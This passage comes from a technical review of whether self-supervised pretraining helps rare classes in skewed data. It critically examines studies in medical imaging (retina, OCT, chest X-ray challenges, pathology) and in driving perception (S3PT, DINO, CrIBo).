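Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that SSL should help rare classes most. They assume that pretraining turns each image into a single number Z, which follows a bell curve in each class. The two curves have means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. For the best possible classifier, they prove that

rare-class error ≤ e^(−D)/√λ

frequent-class error ≤ √λ · e^(−D)

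where λ is the ratio of rare to frequent cases and D = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²) measures how well Z separates the classes. They then assume that SSL features have a larger D than the raw images.

Suppose λ = 0.04 and pretraining raises D from 3 to 4 by moving the averages from 4.9 to 5.7 standard deviations apart. The bound falls from 0.249 to 0.092 for the rare class and from 0.010 to 0.004 for the frequent class. The rare class gains 16 points and the frequent class less than one, which matches the experiment. But both bounds fall by the same factor, about 2.7, so the rare class gains more points only because it had more errors to begin with. Any improvement in the features would have the same effect, including one from better labels or a better network.

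A lower upper bound on the error also doesn't guarantee a lower error. Here, under the same assumptions, the exact error does fall, from 3.7% to 1.2% for the rare class and from about 0.1% to 0.03% for the frequent one. These values are much smaller than the bounds. A more serious problem is that the argument compares SSL features with raw images. A supervised network learns features too, and the theorem doesn't imply that its D is smaller.

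Another theorem in the paper concerns the classifier's threshold, which depends partly on the midpoint between the class averages. Skewed labels make this midpoint harder to estimate. With 5,000 labelled examples, the chance that the estimate is off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation is at most 19% at r = 0.025, and practically zero with balanced classes. This gives a reason for skewed labels to do harm, but it doesn't show that skewed pretraining data does, because μ₁, μ₂ and σ are assumed to stay the same whatever the pretraining data contains. Zhang and colleagues had criticised Yang and Xu for making essentially this assumption.

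### Changing the balance of the pretraining scans

In *Investigating the Impact of Imbalanced Medical Data*, Laufer, Brokmann and colleagues (2025) varied the class mix and size of the pretraining data and kept the labelled data fixed. Their self-supervised task was relative patch location, in which a network takes two patches of an image and predicts where one lies relative to the other.

Each network was fine-tuned on labelled photographs of the retina to grade diabetic eye disease. The scores are weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct grade beyond chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. Without pretraining, the score was 47.5%.

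| Ratio of diseased to healthy images in pretraining | 9,048 images | 18,096 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy only) | 49.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.3 | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| 0.6 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| 1 (balanced) | 45.6% | 52.8% |
| Original mix | 51.8% | 52.6% |

Networks pretrained only on healthy eyes did at least as well as networks pretrained on balanced data. Doubling the number of images raised the average over the first four rows by 4.1 points. Laufer and colleagues conclude that dataset size matters more than class balance, that the results don't support the explanation by Zhang and colleagues, and that nobody should discard pretraining images just to balance the classes.

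The practical advice is sensible, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of skew. Only 1,000 labelled images were available for fine-tuning, and 100 of those served as the test set. Over three runs, standard deviations reached 7.7 points for the scores in the table and 10.8 for the score without pretraining. The size effect of 4.1 points is also uncertain.

In a second test, on lung nodules, pretraining raised AUC from 94.7% to between 96.5% and 98.7%, and balance again had no consistent effect. More data helped when pretraining used LUNA scans, but the largest set was the entire collection, so it included the test scans, without their labels. With scans from STOIC, a COVID-19 collection, increasing the set from 590 to 1,200 scans lowered the average AUC slightly.

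A control with random labels makes the nodule result hard to interpret. Laufer and colleagues pretrained some networks to predict randomly assigned labels, which teach nothing about anatomy. On the full LUNA collection, these networks reached an AUC of 98.7%, the same as networks pretrained on relative patch location, and on STOIC they did slightly better. If the content of the pretraining task hardly affects performance, the balance of the pretraining images can hardly affect it either. Insensitivity to balance is then no evidence that SSL learned robust features, just as it isn't for the random encoder, whose relative gap is zero. On the retina images, random labels did much worse than patch location, so the SSL task contributed something there.

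Balancing whole scans may also do little to balance the patches. A scan with a nodule counts as diseased, but most of its 27 patches still show ordinary tissue.

### Supervised and self-supervised training on the same small datasets

None of these experiments compares SSL with supervised pretraining. Espis, Marzi and Diciotti (2025), in *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, made that comparison on four two-class tasks:

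| Task | Images | Average training set |
|---|---|---|
| Aged over 20, or 20 and under | Brain MRI | 843 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | Brain MRI (ADNI collection) | 771 |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Children's chest X-rays | 1,214 |
| Abnormal blood vessels under the retina, or healthy | Optical coherence tomography (OCT) | 33,484 |

For each task, they built training sets of the same size with five class mixes, from 10% healthy and 90% diseased to the reverse. In the age task, the younger group took the place of the healthy one. They also set the share of labeled images to 100%, 10% or 5%, with an additional 1% setting for OCT. They repeated the small tasks with 30 random seeds and OCT with five, and always tested on balanced data.

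The study trained the same network, a ResNet-34, either with labels or with VICReg. On OCT images, it also tested MAE with a vision Transformer. It then trained a linear probe on each encoder using the available labels. Self-supervised pretraining could use every image in the training set, while supervised training could use only the labelled ones.

Supervised learning (SL) was generally more accurate than self-supervised learning (SSL), even when few images had labels. The exception was OCT with 1% of the labels, where both SSL methods were much more accurate than SL and MAE was the most accurate. Espis and colleagues conclude more broadly that SSL was better when a much larger training set was available, but SL was still generally more accurate on OCT with 5% or more of the labels.

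SL was also more robust to skew in most settings. All the methods lost the most performance when only 10% of the training images came from healthy people, and SSL usually lost more than SL. The researchers suggest that healthy people vary more than patients do, so a network needs more examples of them. A training set with 10% patients has the same r, about 0.11, but reduced performance less. Healthy cases usually outnumber diseased ones in practice, so the mix that hurt SSL most is the less common one.

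The Alzheimer's task was the only one where SL was not generally more robust. Even there, SSL fell more sharply than SL when healthy people made up only 10% of the data, so any advantage for SSL must have come from the milder mixes or from the mix with few patients. Any such advantage may also be a floor effect, since a model that starts near chance has fewer points to lose. A fall in AUC from 60% to 55% is smaller than one from 90% to 80%, but it removes half of the model's advantage over guessing rather than a quarter.

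### How fair was the comparison?

Espis and colleagues pretrained SSL only on the small dataset for the final task. With 100% of the labels, SSL therefore had the same images as SL but less information about them. In practice, SSL is attractive because it can use a hospital's unlabelled archive. They acknowledge this and call their results a conservative estimate of what SSL can do. The experiment suggests only that somebody with one small dataset and no archive should not start with SSL.

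Freezing the encoder probably favoured SL as well. The supervised encoder had already been trained on the final task, so it lost little when only the last layer was retrained. The VICReg encoder had not, and only the 513 weights in that layer could be adapted to the task. Zhang and colleagues left frozen encoders out of their study because such encoders rarely do well on medical tasks, and found that fine-tuning the whole network from the start worked best.

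SL also used a loss weighted by inverse class frequency in both stages. With 77 healthy people and 694 patients, each healthy person counted about nine times as much, so the two classes had equal influence. VICReg's pretraining had no such correction. Weighting SL's loss is fair, since anyone with labels can do it easily, and the resampling results on lung nodules show how much a simple correction can achieve. But it makes SL a much stronger baseline than the unweighted version that Liu and colleagues used.

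Both methods received the same image alterations during pretraining, which removes an advantage that SSL has in some studies. Zhang and colleagues found that SSL's benefit in outlining nodules shrank as they altered the training images more strongly, and that several methods then did worse than starting from random weights. But Espis and colleagues altered their images only mildly, rotating them by up to 15 degrees and shifting them by up to 5 pixels, to preserve the medical content. SL can work without alterations, but VICReg learns little from matching nearly identical copies of an image.

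### Would another self-supervised method have done better?

VICReg may have been an unlucky choice. *Intra-video Positive Pairs in Self-Supervised Learning for Ultrasound* (VanBerlo, Hoey and colleagues, 2024) compared it with SimCLR on a private collection that included 20,000 unlabelled lung ultrasound videos. The researchers fine-tuned on images from 5% of the labelled patients and repeated this with 20 separate groups. For detecting the absence of lung sliding, a sign of a collapsed lung, the average AUC was 81.2% for SimCLR, 69.0% for VICReg and 78.3% for a network pretrained with labels on ImageNet. For telling healthy from diseased lung tissue, it was 93.8% for SimCLR, 91.7% for VICReg and 89.6% for the ImageNet network.

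The rare class made up 11.7% of the lung-sliding images, but VanBerlo and colleagues did not vary this imbalance. They used default settings, and they started every SSL run from ImageNet weights, so no run was label-free.

Sharma, Kodi and Padmanabhan (2026), in *A Self Supervised Learning Framework for Imbalanced Medical Imaging Datasets*, provide a broader comparison. They pretrained eight existing SSL methods and one of their own on each of 11 small-image medical datasets, then trained a linear probe on the same data. Three of the datasets show how much the choice of method can matter:

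| Method | Breast ultrasound (r = 0.37), AUC | Chest X-rays (r = 0.35), AUC | Skin lesions (r = 0.017), AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 80.9% | 98.4% | 87.6% |
| SimCLR | 85.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| VICReg | 58.5% | 96.5% | 86.6% |
| BYOL | 53.2% | 97.5% | 76.7% |

On breast ultrasound, SimCLR did well, but VICReg and BYOL were close to guessing. Their accuracies were 73.5% and 73.2%, and always predicting the larger class would have given 73.1%. On the chest X-rays, which come from the same collection that Espis and colleagues used for pneumonia, VICReg did better than SimCLR. So replacing VICReg with SimCLR might have changed some of their results, but not necessarily the one on pneumonia.

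Sharma and colleagues say their method, which combines features from two different images, works especially well on imbalanced data. It beat the best existing method by 4.3 points of accuracy on a skewed set of retinal photographs and by 3.1 on the skin lesions, but was almost 11 points worse than the best on a fairly balanced set of tissue slides. The datasets also differ in size, difficulty and type of image, and the study has no balanced versions of them, so it can't show whether skew caused the difference. It also has no supervised baseline, so it can't show whether SSL handles skew better than SL does.

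### Why the result differs from the one on photographs

*Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of resampling and augmentation, lists the conflict between Liu and colleagues and Espis and colleagues as an open question. The two experiments differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | Liu and colleagues, ImageNet-LT | Espis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining images | 14,000 to 116,000 | About 800 to 33,000 |
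| Classes | 1,000 | 2 |
| Images per class when balanced | 14 to 116 | About 390 to 16,700 |
| Skewed values of r | 0.004 and 0.0025 | 0.43 and 0.11 |
| Where the skew was | Pretraining data only | Pretraining data and labels |
| Supervised loss | Unweighted | Weighted by class |
| SSL methods | MoCo v2, SimSiam | VICReg, MAE |

The usual explanation for SL's better results on the medical datasets is their small size, but results on ImageNet-LT complicate this. There, less data favoured SSL: MoCo v2 overtook SL on the pretraining classes only when the dataset was smallest, and the medical datasets were smaller still. The number of images per class may explain the difference. With 14,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, SL had an average of only 14 examples per class, while the Alzheimer's task offered almost 400. The medical datasets were small for SSL because it learns from the whole pool of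 images, but they were not especially small for SL, which had only one distinction to learn.

The OCT results fit this account. With 1% of the labels, SL had about 335 images to learn from, while SSL could pretrain on 33,484, and SSL performed better. In the Alzheimer's task, 5% of the labels meant only about 39 images, but SSL had fewer than 800 to pretrain on and generally did worse than SL. SSL needed a large pool of unlabelled images, not just scarce labels, to outperform SL. OCT differs from brain scans in other ways, so a cleaner test would be to shrink the OCT pool to 800 images while keeping the same 335 labels.

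Pool size explains the accuracies better than it explains the robustness. On OCT, Espis and colleagues found that SSL had limited robustness to skew, even though their pool was larger than some on which Liu and colleagues had found an advantage. With 1% of the labels, MAE's lead was greatest when the classes were balanced, so skew reduced it. MAE's loss doesn't depend on the mix of images in a batch, so the skewed labels are a more likely cause. With 335 labels split 90% to 10%, the final layer had about 33 examples of the rare class, whereas the ImageNet probe had about 1,280 for every class. The class weights could also account for much of the reversal, because they reduced the weakness in SL that the earlier comparison had measured.

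## Large-scale medical pretraining and long-tailed medical benchmarks

Hospitals hold far more unlabelled scans than the controlled medical experiments used. Several groups have pretrained on such archives without balancing common and rare diseases. None of them had a balanced archive of the same size for comparison, so their results can't show how much the imbalance harmed pretraining, or whether it would have harmed SL more. The results can show whether a system that uses SSL recognises rare diseases better than one that doesn't, but only if the researchers score rare diseases separately, which many don't do.

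### Pretraining on 100 million scans

Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning from 100 Million Medical Images*, assembled three collections for pretraining: 1.3 million X-rays, 105 million two-dimensional images of several kinds (including the X-rays) and 24,440 three-dimensional CT scans of the head. They give no results by class frequency, so they did not measure whether SSL addresses the long tail in medicine, although other researchers have cited the work as an example of this.

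Ghesu and colleagues use a version of SwAV that keeps its equal-size rule, which Assran and colleagues consider harmful on skewed data. But with 3,000 prototypes, each receives about 0.03% of the images on average, so a finding that rare could fill one by itself. Ghesu and colleagues don't report whether any prototype came to represent a rare finding.

The method does correct the skew between image types. CT slices made up 72% of the large collection, MRI slices 25%, X-rays about 1% and ultrasound the rest. Mixing these types in one batch made training unstable, so the method gives each of the four types a quarter of every batch and clusters it separately. This correction needs no disease labels, because a hospital always knows which machine produced an image. It doesn't correct the skew between diseases within each type.

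The table shows AUC on three of the tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | SwAV on ImageNet | Ghesu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesions on X-rays | 77% | 90% | 94% |
| The same, with 10% of the labelled images | 53% | 80% | 85% |
| Brain metastases on MRI | 91.3% | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| Bleeding in the brain on CT | 87% | not tested | 94% |

For lung lesions, the usual supervised pretraining on ImageNet reached 91%, three points below self-supervised learning (SSL). The gain was similar on a fourth task, detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The seven-point gain for bleeding came partly from extra labels for the type of bleed and the affected slices, so SSL accounts for only some of it.

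The chest models were pretrained only on the 1.3 million X-rays, and the bleeding model only on the CT scans. The collection of 105 million images could therefore have contributed only to the result on brain metastases, where the gain was two points. None of the findings with published test counts was rare in the test data either. Lung lesions and collapsed lungs each appeared in 39% of their test X-rays, and metastases appeared in 16% of the MRI slices.

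### Skin conditions and the "Other" class

In *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) pretrained SimCLR on ImageNet without labels and then on 454,295 unlabelled photographs of skin. In a third stage, they used two different photographs of the same patient's condition as the two views. Bansal and colleagues' theorem requires independent pairs, and two such photographs come closer to this than two crops of one photograph do.

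After fine-tuning on 15,340 labelled cases, the best self-supervised network classified 70.0% of test cases correctly. A network pretrained with labels on ImageNet reached 63.4%, and one pretrained on a larger labelled set of 14 million photographs reached 68.5%. The self-supervised network's advantage was therefore 6.6 percentage points over the first but only 1.5 over the second. On chest X-rays, its AUC was 77.3%, compared with 76.3% and 77.2% for the two supervised networks.

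The skin photographs covered 419 conditions. Azizi and colleagues kept the 26 most common, each with at least 100 training cases, as separate classes and merged the other 393 into a 27th class called "Other". That class made up 21% of the test set, or about 870 cases, so each of the 393 conditions had only about two test cases on average.

The 26 conditions also differ greatly in frequency. Acne, eczema and psoriasis each made up more than 10% of the training data, and melanoma less than 1%. Average sensitivity gives each condition equal weight. For the largest network, replacing supervised ImageNet pretraining with SSL on ImageNet and then skin photographs raised average sensitivity from 45.8% to 51.6% and overall accuracy from 63.4% to 68.3%. If only the few most common conditions had improved, average sensitivity would have risen much less. But the gap between the two measures hardly changed,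 from 17.5 points to 16.7. SSL seems to have helped across the 26 conditions without doing much to close the gap between the common and less common ones.

The later paper *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) tests what SSL adds to very large supervised pretraining. Its system, REMEDIS, starts from a network trained on about 300 million labelled photographs, continues training with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images, and is then fine-tuned on each task. The table compares REMEDIS with fine-tuning the supervised network directly. Scores are AUC, except for skin conditions, where they are the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the model's top three.

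| Task | Same source as the training data | New source, no retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 92.3% → 92.6% | 75.5% → 76.3% |
| Swelling of the central retina | 89.1% → 90.2% | 71.8% → 73.1% |
| Five findings on chest X-rays | 81.6% → 83.3% | 78.5% → 79.8% |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 91.6% → 95.4% | 79.1% → 87.6% |
| Survival with colorectal cancer | 69.9% → 74.8% | 66.4% → 71.2% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 86.9% → 87.0% | 71.1% → 72.5% |

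SSL improved every score, although the 0.1-point gain on mammograms from the original source was not statistically significant. Azizi and colleagues describe the benefit as robustness, but they mean robustness to a change of hospital or country, not to class imbalance. The chest X-ray task covers only the five most common of 14 findings, and the skin task again merges 393 conditions into "Other".

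The skin test at the new source is the closest to a test of rare classes. Its cases came from Australian skin cancer clinics, where melanoma and other skin cancers are much more common than in the training data, so poor performance on melanoma would lower a model's score more there. SSL added 0.8 points on this test and 0.3 at the original source, which is mildly encouraging. But the patients and the method of diagnosis also changed, and we can't tell from an overall score whether melanoma accounts for the difference.

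### Rare blood cells with few labels

The clearest success on rare medical classes comes from Nielsen, Wenderoth and colleagues' *Self-Supervision for Medical Image Classification* (2023). They continued training ImageNet-pretrained networks with DINO on three skewed collections: bone marrow cells, images from inside the digestive tract, and skin lesions. The bone marrow collection has 171,374 images in 21 classes. The three largest classes have more than 25,000 images each, and the three smallest have fewer than 50 each (r below 0.002).

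The researchers then froze each network and trained a standard classifier, a support vector machine, on its features. They varied the maximum number of labels per class, using every available image when a class had fewer. The table gives the average of the per-class accuracies:

| Training | Bone marrow cells | Digestive tract | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL, up to 5 labels per class | 48% | 52% | 36% |
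| SSL, up to 25 | 65% | 61% | 51% |
| SSL, up to 100 | 72% | 62% | 62% |
| SSL, up to 250 | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| SSL, up to 1,000 | 70% | 62% | 73% |
| SL on all labels, Nielsen and colleagues' own network | 51% | 56% | 63% |
| SL on all labels, earlier published result | 69% | 62% | 67% |

With at most 100 labels per class, about 1% of the bone marrow labels, SSL did slightly better than the published supervised network. The gain came from the rare cell types. SSL averaged 74% on the half of the classes with the fewest examples, compared with 64% for the published network, and 71% on the other half, compared with 73%.

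Capping the labels at 100 per class also makes them much more balanced, which could help rare classes regardless of the features. Nielsen and colleagues controlled for this by training their supervised network on the same capped labels. It reached only 56% and did worse on every class, so SSL's advantage did not come from the cap alone. The SSL model had also learned from all the unlabelled training images, much as a hospital with a large archive and few labels could train one.

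The size of the gain on rare cells is less certain. The smallest class had six training images, which leaves two or three for testing. One more correct answer in that class would raise the average for the smaller half of the classes by three to five points. The described split is also by image, not by patient, so cells from one patient probably appear in both training and testing. That could make a rare class easier to recognise if most of its images come from a few people.

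More labels eventually made the bone marrow results worse. Accuracy fell from 73% to 70% as the cap rose from 250 to 1,000 labels per class, and Nielsen and colleagues traced the whole drop to the smaller classes. Those classes had no more labels to add, so raising the cap added labels only to the larger classes and made the data more skewed. The features stayed the same, so the skewed labels caused the drop, as they had with the lung nodules. This happened even though the classifier already weighted each class inversely to its size. The researchers saw no drop when they repeated the test without the smaller classes, but they stopped at 250 labels per class, before the drop had begun in the full data.

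### Common and rare findings in the chest X-ray challenges

CXR-LT is a series of public competitions on long-tailed chest X-rays. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes the second edition, for which the organisers collected 377,110 X-rays with 45 labels and used 40 of the labels in the main task. The winning entry scored 56.7% on labels that apply to more than 10% of the images, 26.3% on those that apply to between 1% and 10%, and 13.6% on rarer ones. The next three entries scored within about a percentage point of the winner in each group.

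These scores are average precision. The organisers rank the test images by the model's score for a finding, calculate at each true case what share of the images ranked so far have the finding, and average those shares. This measure falls as a finding gets rarer, even if the model separates patients with the finding from those without it equally well. For example, a model might flag 80% of patients who have a disease and 5% of those who don't. If 20% of patients have the disease, 80% of the flagged patients have it, but if only 0.5% of patients have the disease, about 7% of the flagged patients do.

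The fall from 56.7% to 13.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that models have worse features for rare findings. Errors in the labels also lower the scores. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and when people checked a sample by hand, 71% of its positive labels were correct, averaged across findings.

The latest edition uses test labels that radiologists have reviewed. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, report average precision for six entries trained on 142,928 X-rays and tested on 1,400. The overall score covers 29 findings and the label "normal":

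| Entry | Over 10% of images | 1–10% | 0.1–1% | Under 0.1% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.4% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 82.6% | 58.5% |
| Second | 73.6% | 48.9% | 45.5% | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Third | 69.5% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Fourth | 69.0% | 42.9% | 35.9% | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Fifth | 66.1% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 25.8% | 39.5% |
| Sixth | 56.8% | 28.1% | 15.7% | 3.8% | 23.6% |

The winner's ten-point lead over the second entry comes almost entirely from the six findings in the rarest group. A third of the lead comes from hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), on which the winner scored 100% and the second entry 1.3%. The six entries' scores for this finding match what a test set with only one positive image would produce. With one such image, average precision is 1 divided by its rank, so the winner would have ranked it first and the second entry about 77th.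 Because so much of the lead may depend on one X-ray, the contest is weak evidence of which method handles very rare diseases best.

### What the leading entries relied on

Few leading entries relied on SSL. In 2024, eight of the nine teams that the organisers selected used supervised pretraining or transferred an existing model, and five reweighted the loss towards rare findings. The winner used a generative model to create 100 new images for each rare disease. In 2026, the table lists no self-supervised pretraining for any of the six entries. They started from networks trained on ImageNet or other chest X-rays, and five used a loss designed for skewed labels. SSL may still have played a part, because the winner used ConvNeXt V2, which was introduced with masked-reconstruction pretraining.

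One 2024 entry did depend on SSL. The team pretrained a large vision Transformer with DINOv2, which combines self-distillation with masked prediction, on over 710,000 chest X-rays, including MIMIC-CXR, the source of the challenge's images. The entry came sixth in the main task, with 26.9% against the winner's 28.1%. It came third in a second task, whose 26 labels left out the rare findings added that year. The higher rank would fit a weakness on rare findings, but the second task also differed in having hand-checked labels and only 406 test cases.

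The same entry shows why good features may not be enough. In the second task, it had the best AUC, 83.6%, so it ranked patients well. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, was only 26.5%, compared with 49.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner, this team did not reweight its loss, so its model may have scored too few true cases above 0.5.

The worst failure of a medical foundation model (a large network pretrained for many uses) was in the 2026 challenge, on azygos lobe, a rare and harmless variant in which a vein separates off part of the right upper lung. The fourth-placed entry started from Ark+, which had learned from the labels of more than 700,000 chest X-rays, and its average precision on azygos lobe was 1.2%. The third and fifth entries, which started from ImageNet weights, scored 89.2% and 69.3%. Yet the Ark+ entry had the best score on pneumothorax,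 another finding in the rarest group, at 68.9%.

Dong and colleagues don't explain the failure. Labelled pretraining may have discarded a feature that none of its labels required, as in Liu and colleagues' theory, but the ImageNet networks had no labels for it either. Another possible cause is that the team averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, some of which may have cut off the top of the lung. Whatever the cause, pretraining on hundreds of thousands of X-rays did not ensure that the team's entry could recognise a rare finding that other entries recognised easily.

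Models that had learned from images paired with text did best in the challenges on findings without any training labels. All three leading entries in the 2026 version of this task used such models, and the best averaged 43.2% over six findings. It scored 61.7% on goitre, an enlarged thyroid, which appeared in 9% of the test images. Its 87.8% on scoliosis is less impressive, because scoliosis appeared in 71% of the images and a random ranking would score about 71%. It scored 2.3% on infarction, which appeared in three of 384 images. These findings were "unseen" only in the sense that the models had no labels for them, and the winning model had trained on radiology reports that may well have mentioned goitre.

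### Rare cancers and hidden subgroups

Pathologists must recognise many rare tumour types, and researchers have begun testing foundation models on them directly. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) introduces eight benchmarks of rare cancers with 56 subtypes and 2,920 slides, about 52 per subtype. It uses only a few labelled slides to adapt models trained on both images and text.

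*Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) uses the features of four foundation models, without training a classifier, to search an archive of 137 cases in 12 categories for tumours that resemble a new one. Because there is no classifier for skewed labels to bias, this design tests the features more directly than most medical benchmarks do. To connect either kind of test to pretraining imbalance, researchers would need to know how many slides of each tumour the pretraining data contained.

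These benchmarks give each tumour type its own label. A rare type that shares a label with common cases is a hidden subgroup. Suppose 1,000 test images are labelled "melanoma", and 50 of these tumours have little pigment and look different from the rest. A model that detects 900 of the 950 ordinary melanomas but only 10 of the 50 pale ones has a sensitivity of 91%, although it misses four-fifths of the rare type.

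The "Other" class in the dermatology studies is an extreme case, with 393 conditions under one label. The chest X-ray data had a similar problem with the label "No Finding", which originally meant that none of 14 listed findings was present. After the CXR-LT organisers expanded the list to 26, an image with that label could show one of the 12 new findings. They replaced the label with "Normal" in 2024. But Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, so even 45 labels leave most rare findings in broader groups or unlabelled.

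SSL could have an advantage here, because it may represent two kinds of melanoma differently even if they carry the same label. Testing this requires subgroup labels that the supervised network did not see in training. The CXR-LT data could provide them. Researchers could pretrain one network on the 14 original labels and another on the same X-rays without labels, then compare linear probes on the 31 findings that the organisers added later. The challenge rankings don't include such a comparison.

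## Pretraining on driving data

Cars with cameras collect street images much faster than people can label them, and some of the objects that rarely appear in those images are ones a car must not hit. Chan and colleagues cited driving as an area where self-supervised learning had already addressed a long tail, but the study they cited has no results on rare classes. Later work shows gains on some rare road users but doesn't compare self-supervised and supervised learning on the same skewed data.

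### Three kinds of skew in street scenes

In nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest (r = 0.0006), according to *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022).

Objects also differ greatly in size. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2024) report in *PooDLe* that pedestrians occupy less than 0.3% of a frame in BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos. An SSL loss that averages over the whole image gives pedestrians little weight, even if they appear in most images.

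Finally, many frames are nearly the same. A 40-second BDD100K video has about 1,200 frames, and hundreds of them could show the same motorcycle.

Researchers usually score the segmentation of street scenes by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, divided by the number that either the model or the correct labels assign to the class. mIoU is the average over classes. For object detection, researchers use average precision (AP), the measure from the chest X-ray challenges, applied to ranked detections instead of whole images. Averaging AP over classes gives mAP. Both mIoU and mAP count a rare class as much as a common one.

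### Equal clusters of meaning and of area

*S3PT* (Wozniak et al., 2024) adapts CrIBo, an SSL method that extends DINO to scenes with many objects, to driving data. CrIBo divides an image into 32 regions with similar features, averages the features in each region, and assigns each region to learned prototypes. Training makes these assignments agree between two views of a scene and between similar regions of different images.

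CrIBo's uniform cluster prior pushes it towards using all its prototypes equally, although cars are much more common than motorcycles. CrIBo also pushes the regions towards equal areas. With 32 regions, each would cover about 3% of the view, ten times the share that pedestrians occupy in BDD100K, so a region containing a distant pedestrian would consist mostly of something else.

S3PT makes three changes:

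- **Flexible class clusters:** a von Mises-Fisher formulation, which lets some clusters be more tightly packed than others, replaces DINO's.
- **Flexible areas:** the number of regions rises to 128, and the algorithm that evens out their areas runs for one step instead of five.
- **Depth:** distances from lidar, a laser scanner, discourage the method from grouping patches that are far apart. Two similar cars at different distances can then fall into separate regions.

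The lidar is needed only for pretraining. Wozniak and colleagues pretrained a small vision Transformer on nuScenes for 100 epochs, adding the changes one after another. They then froze it and tested it on nuImages, a related set of labelled street images, with either a linear probe or a Mask Transformer, a more powerful segmentation network:

| Pretraining | mIoU, linear probe | mIoU, Mask Transformer |
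|---|---|---|
| CrIBo | 20.50% | 41.67% |
| + flexible class clusters | 26.07% | 45.04% |
| + flexible areas | 28.10% | 47.46% |
| + depth | 37.65% | 51.51% |

According to Wozniak and colleagues, the original CrIBo could not identify the less frequent objects at all, and flexible class clusters began to correct this. The clusters produced about a third of the total gain on each test.

Adding depth produced the largest gain, accounting for 9.6 of the 17.2 points with the linear probe and 4.1 of the 9.8 with the Mask Transformer. Depth does not indicate how common a class is, so class skew can explain only part of CrIBo's failure. No run added depth to the original CrIBo, so depth's share of the gain could differ if it were added first.

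The two changes to the regions helped only when used together. With the linear probe, using 128 regions alone lowered mIoU from 26.1% to 24.2%, and relaxing the areas alone lowered it to 25.2%, but doing both raised it to 28.1%. Wozniak and colleagues suggest that with few regions, several small objects can still end up in the same one.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. The study doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, and a later table lists 50.0% for what seems to be the same final configuration that scored 51.0% here.

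### Plain DINO with a stronger segmentation network

Wozniak and colleagues also trained the small Transformer for 500 epochs with each method and compared the results on nuImages and Cityscapes, another set of street scenes:

| Method | nuImages, linear | nuImages, Mask Transformer | Cityscapes, linear | Cityscapes, Mask Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 35.27% | 58.19% | 28.75% | 53.70% |
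| CrIBo | 37.94% | 50.31% | 30.30% | 44.95% |
| S3PT | 42.13% | 55.70% | 37.32% | 55.41% |

S3PT was better than CrIBo throughout, but DINO was the best on nuImages with the Mask Transformer. DINO's training also encourages even use of prototypes, so this alone can't explain why CrIBo did so much worse than DINO in this test.

One possible reason is that DINO's settings included ten extra small crops per image, each covering 5% to 25% of the image. The settings listed for CrIBo and S3PT include no such crops. A pedestrian takes up a much larger share of a small crop than of the full image, so the crops may reduce the skew in object size without any change to the clusters.

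### Results for individual road users

For 3D object detection, the researchers froze each pretrained network and trained a detector called PETR on its features. The table shows AP for objects up to 60 metres away:

| Class | DINO | CrIBo | S3PT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27.6% | 24.6% | 29.9% |
| Pedestrian | 22.6% | 20.5% | 27.2% |
| Bus | 7.7% | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Motorcycle | 19.7% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
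| Bicycle | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

S3PT beat DINO by 7.8 points on motorcycles and 5.8 on buses, but by only 2.3 on cars. This is the best evidence in the study that S3PT's changes especially help less common classes. However, S3PT uses depth information, which is useful for 3D detection of any class, and the researchers did not repeat this test without it.

Bicycles remained almost undetected, with an AP of 1.4% for S3PT and 3.3% for DINO even within 20 metres. The breakdown leaves out construction vehicles, another uncommon class.

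Small size, as well as rarity, made some classes hard to segment. In a segmentation test of S3PT, IoU was 22% for pedestrians and 47% for motorcycles, although pedestrians are much more common in this kind of data. Processing the image in patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32, which helps with small size but not with rarity, raised the pedestrian score from 14.8% to 22.1% and the car score only from 63.6% to 68.5%.

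Wozniak and colleagues also pretrained on a quarter, half or all of the drives and found that more data helped more than longer training, which they attribute partly to greater diversity. But they used every frame from each selected drive, so the number of images and the variety of scenes grew together. Comparing pretraining on 60,000 frames from a few drives with pretraining on 60,000 spread over all of them would show how much near-repeated frames matter.

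The study does not test self-supervised against supervised learning, because it does not include a supervised version of the same Transformer pretrained on the same skewed images. It lists a supervised detector with an mAP of 36.5%, about twice S3PT's, but that detector used a different network and different pretraining data, and its image encoder had been trained on nuScenes labels.

### Driving videos against labelled photographs

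Wang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on BDD100K videos with several SSL methods and compared it with one trained on ImageNet labels. One of the SSL methods, FlowE, tracks how pixels move between two frames and trains the network to give matching points similar features. Their own method, PooDLe, adds a second loss on pairs of small crops that follow the same part of the scene.

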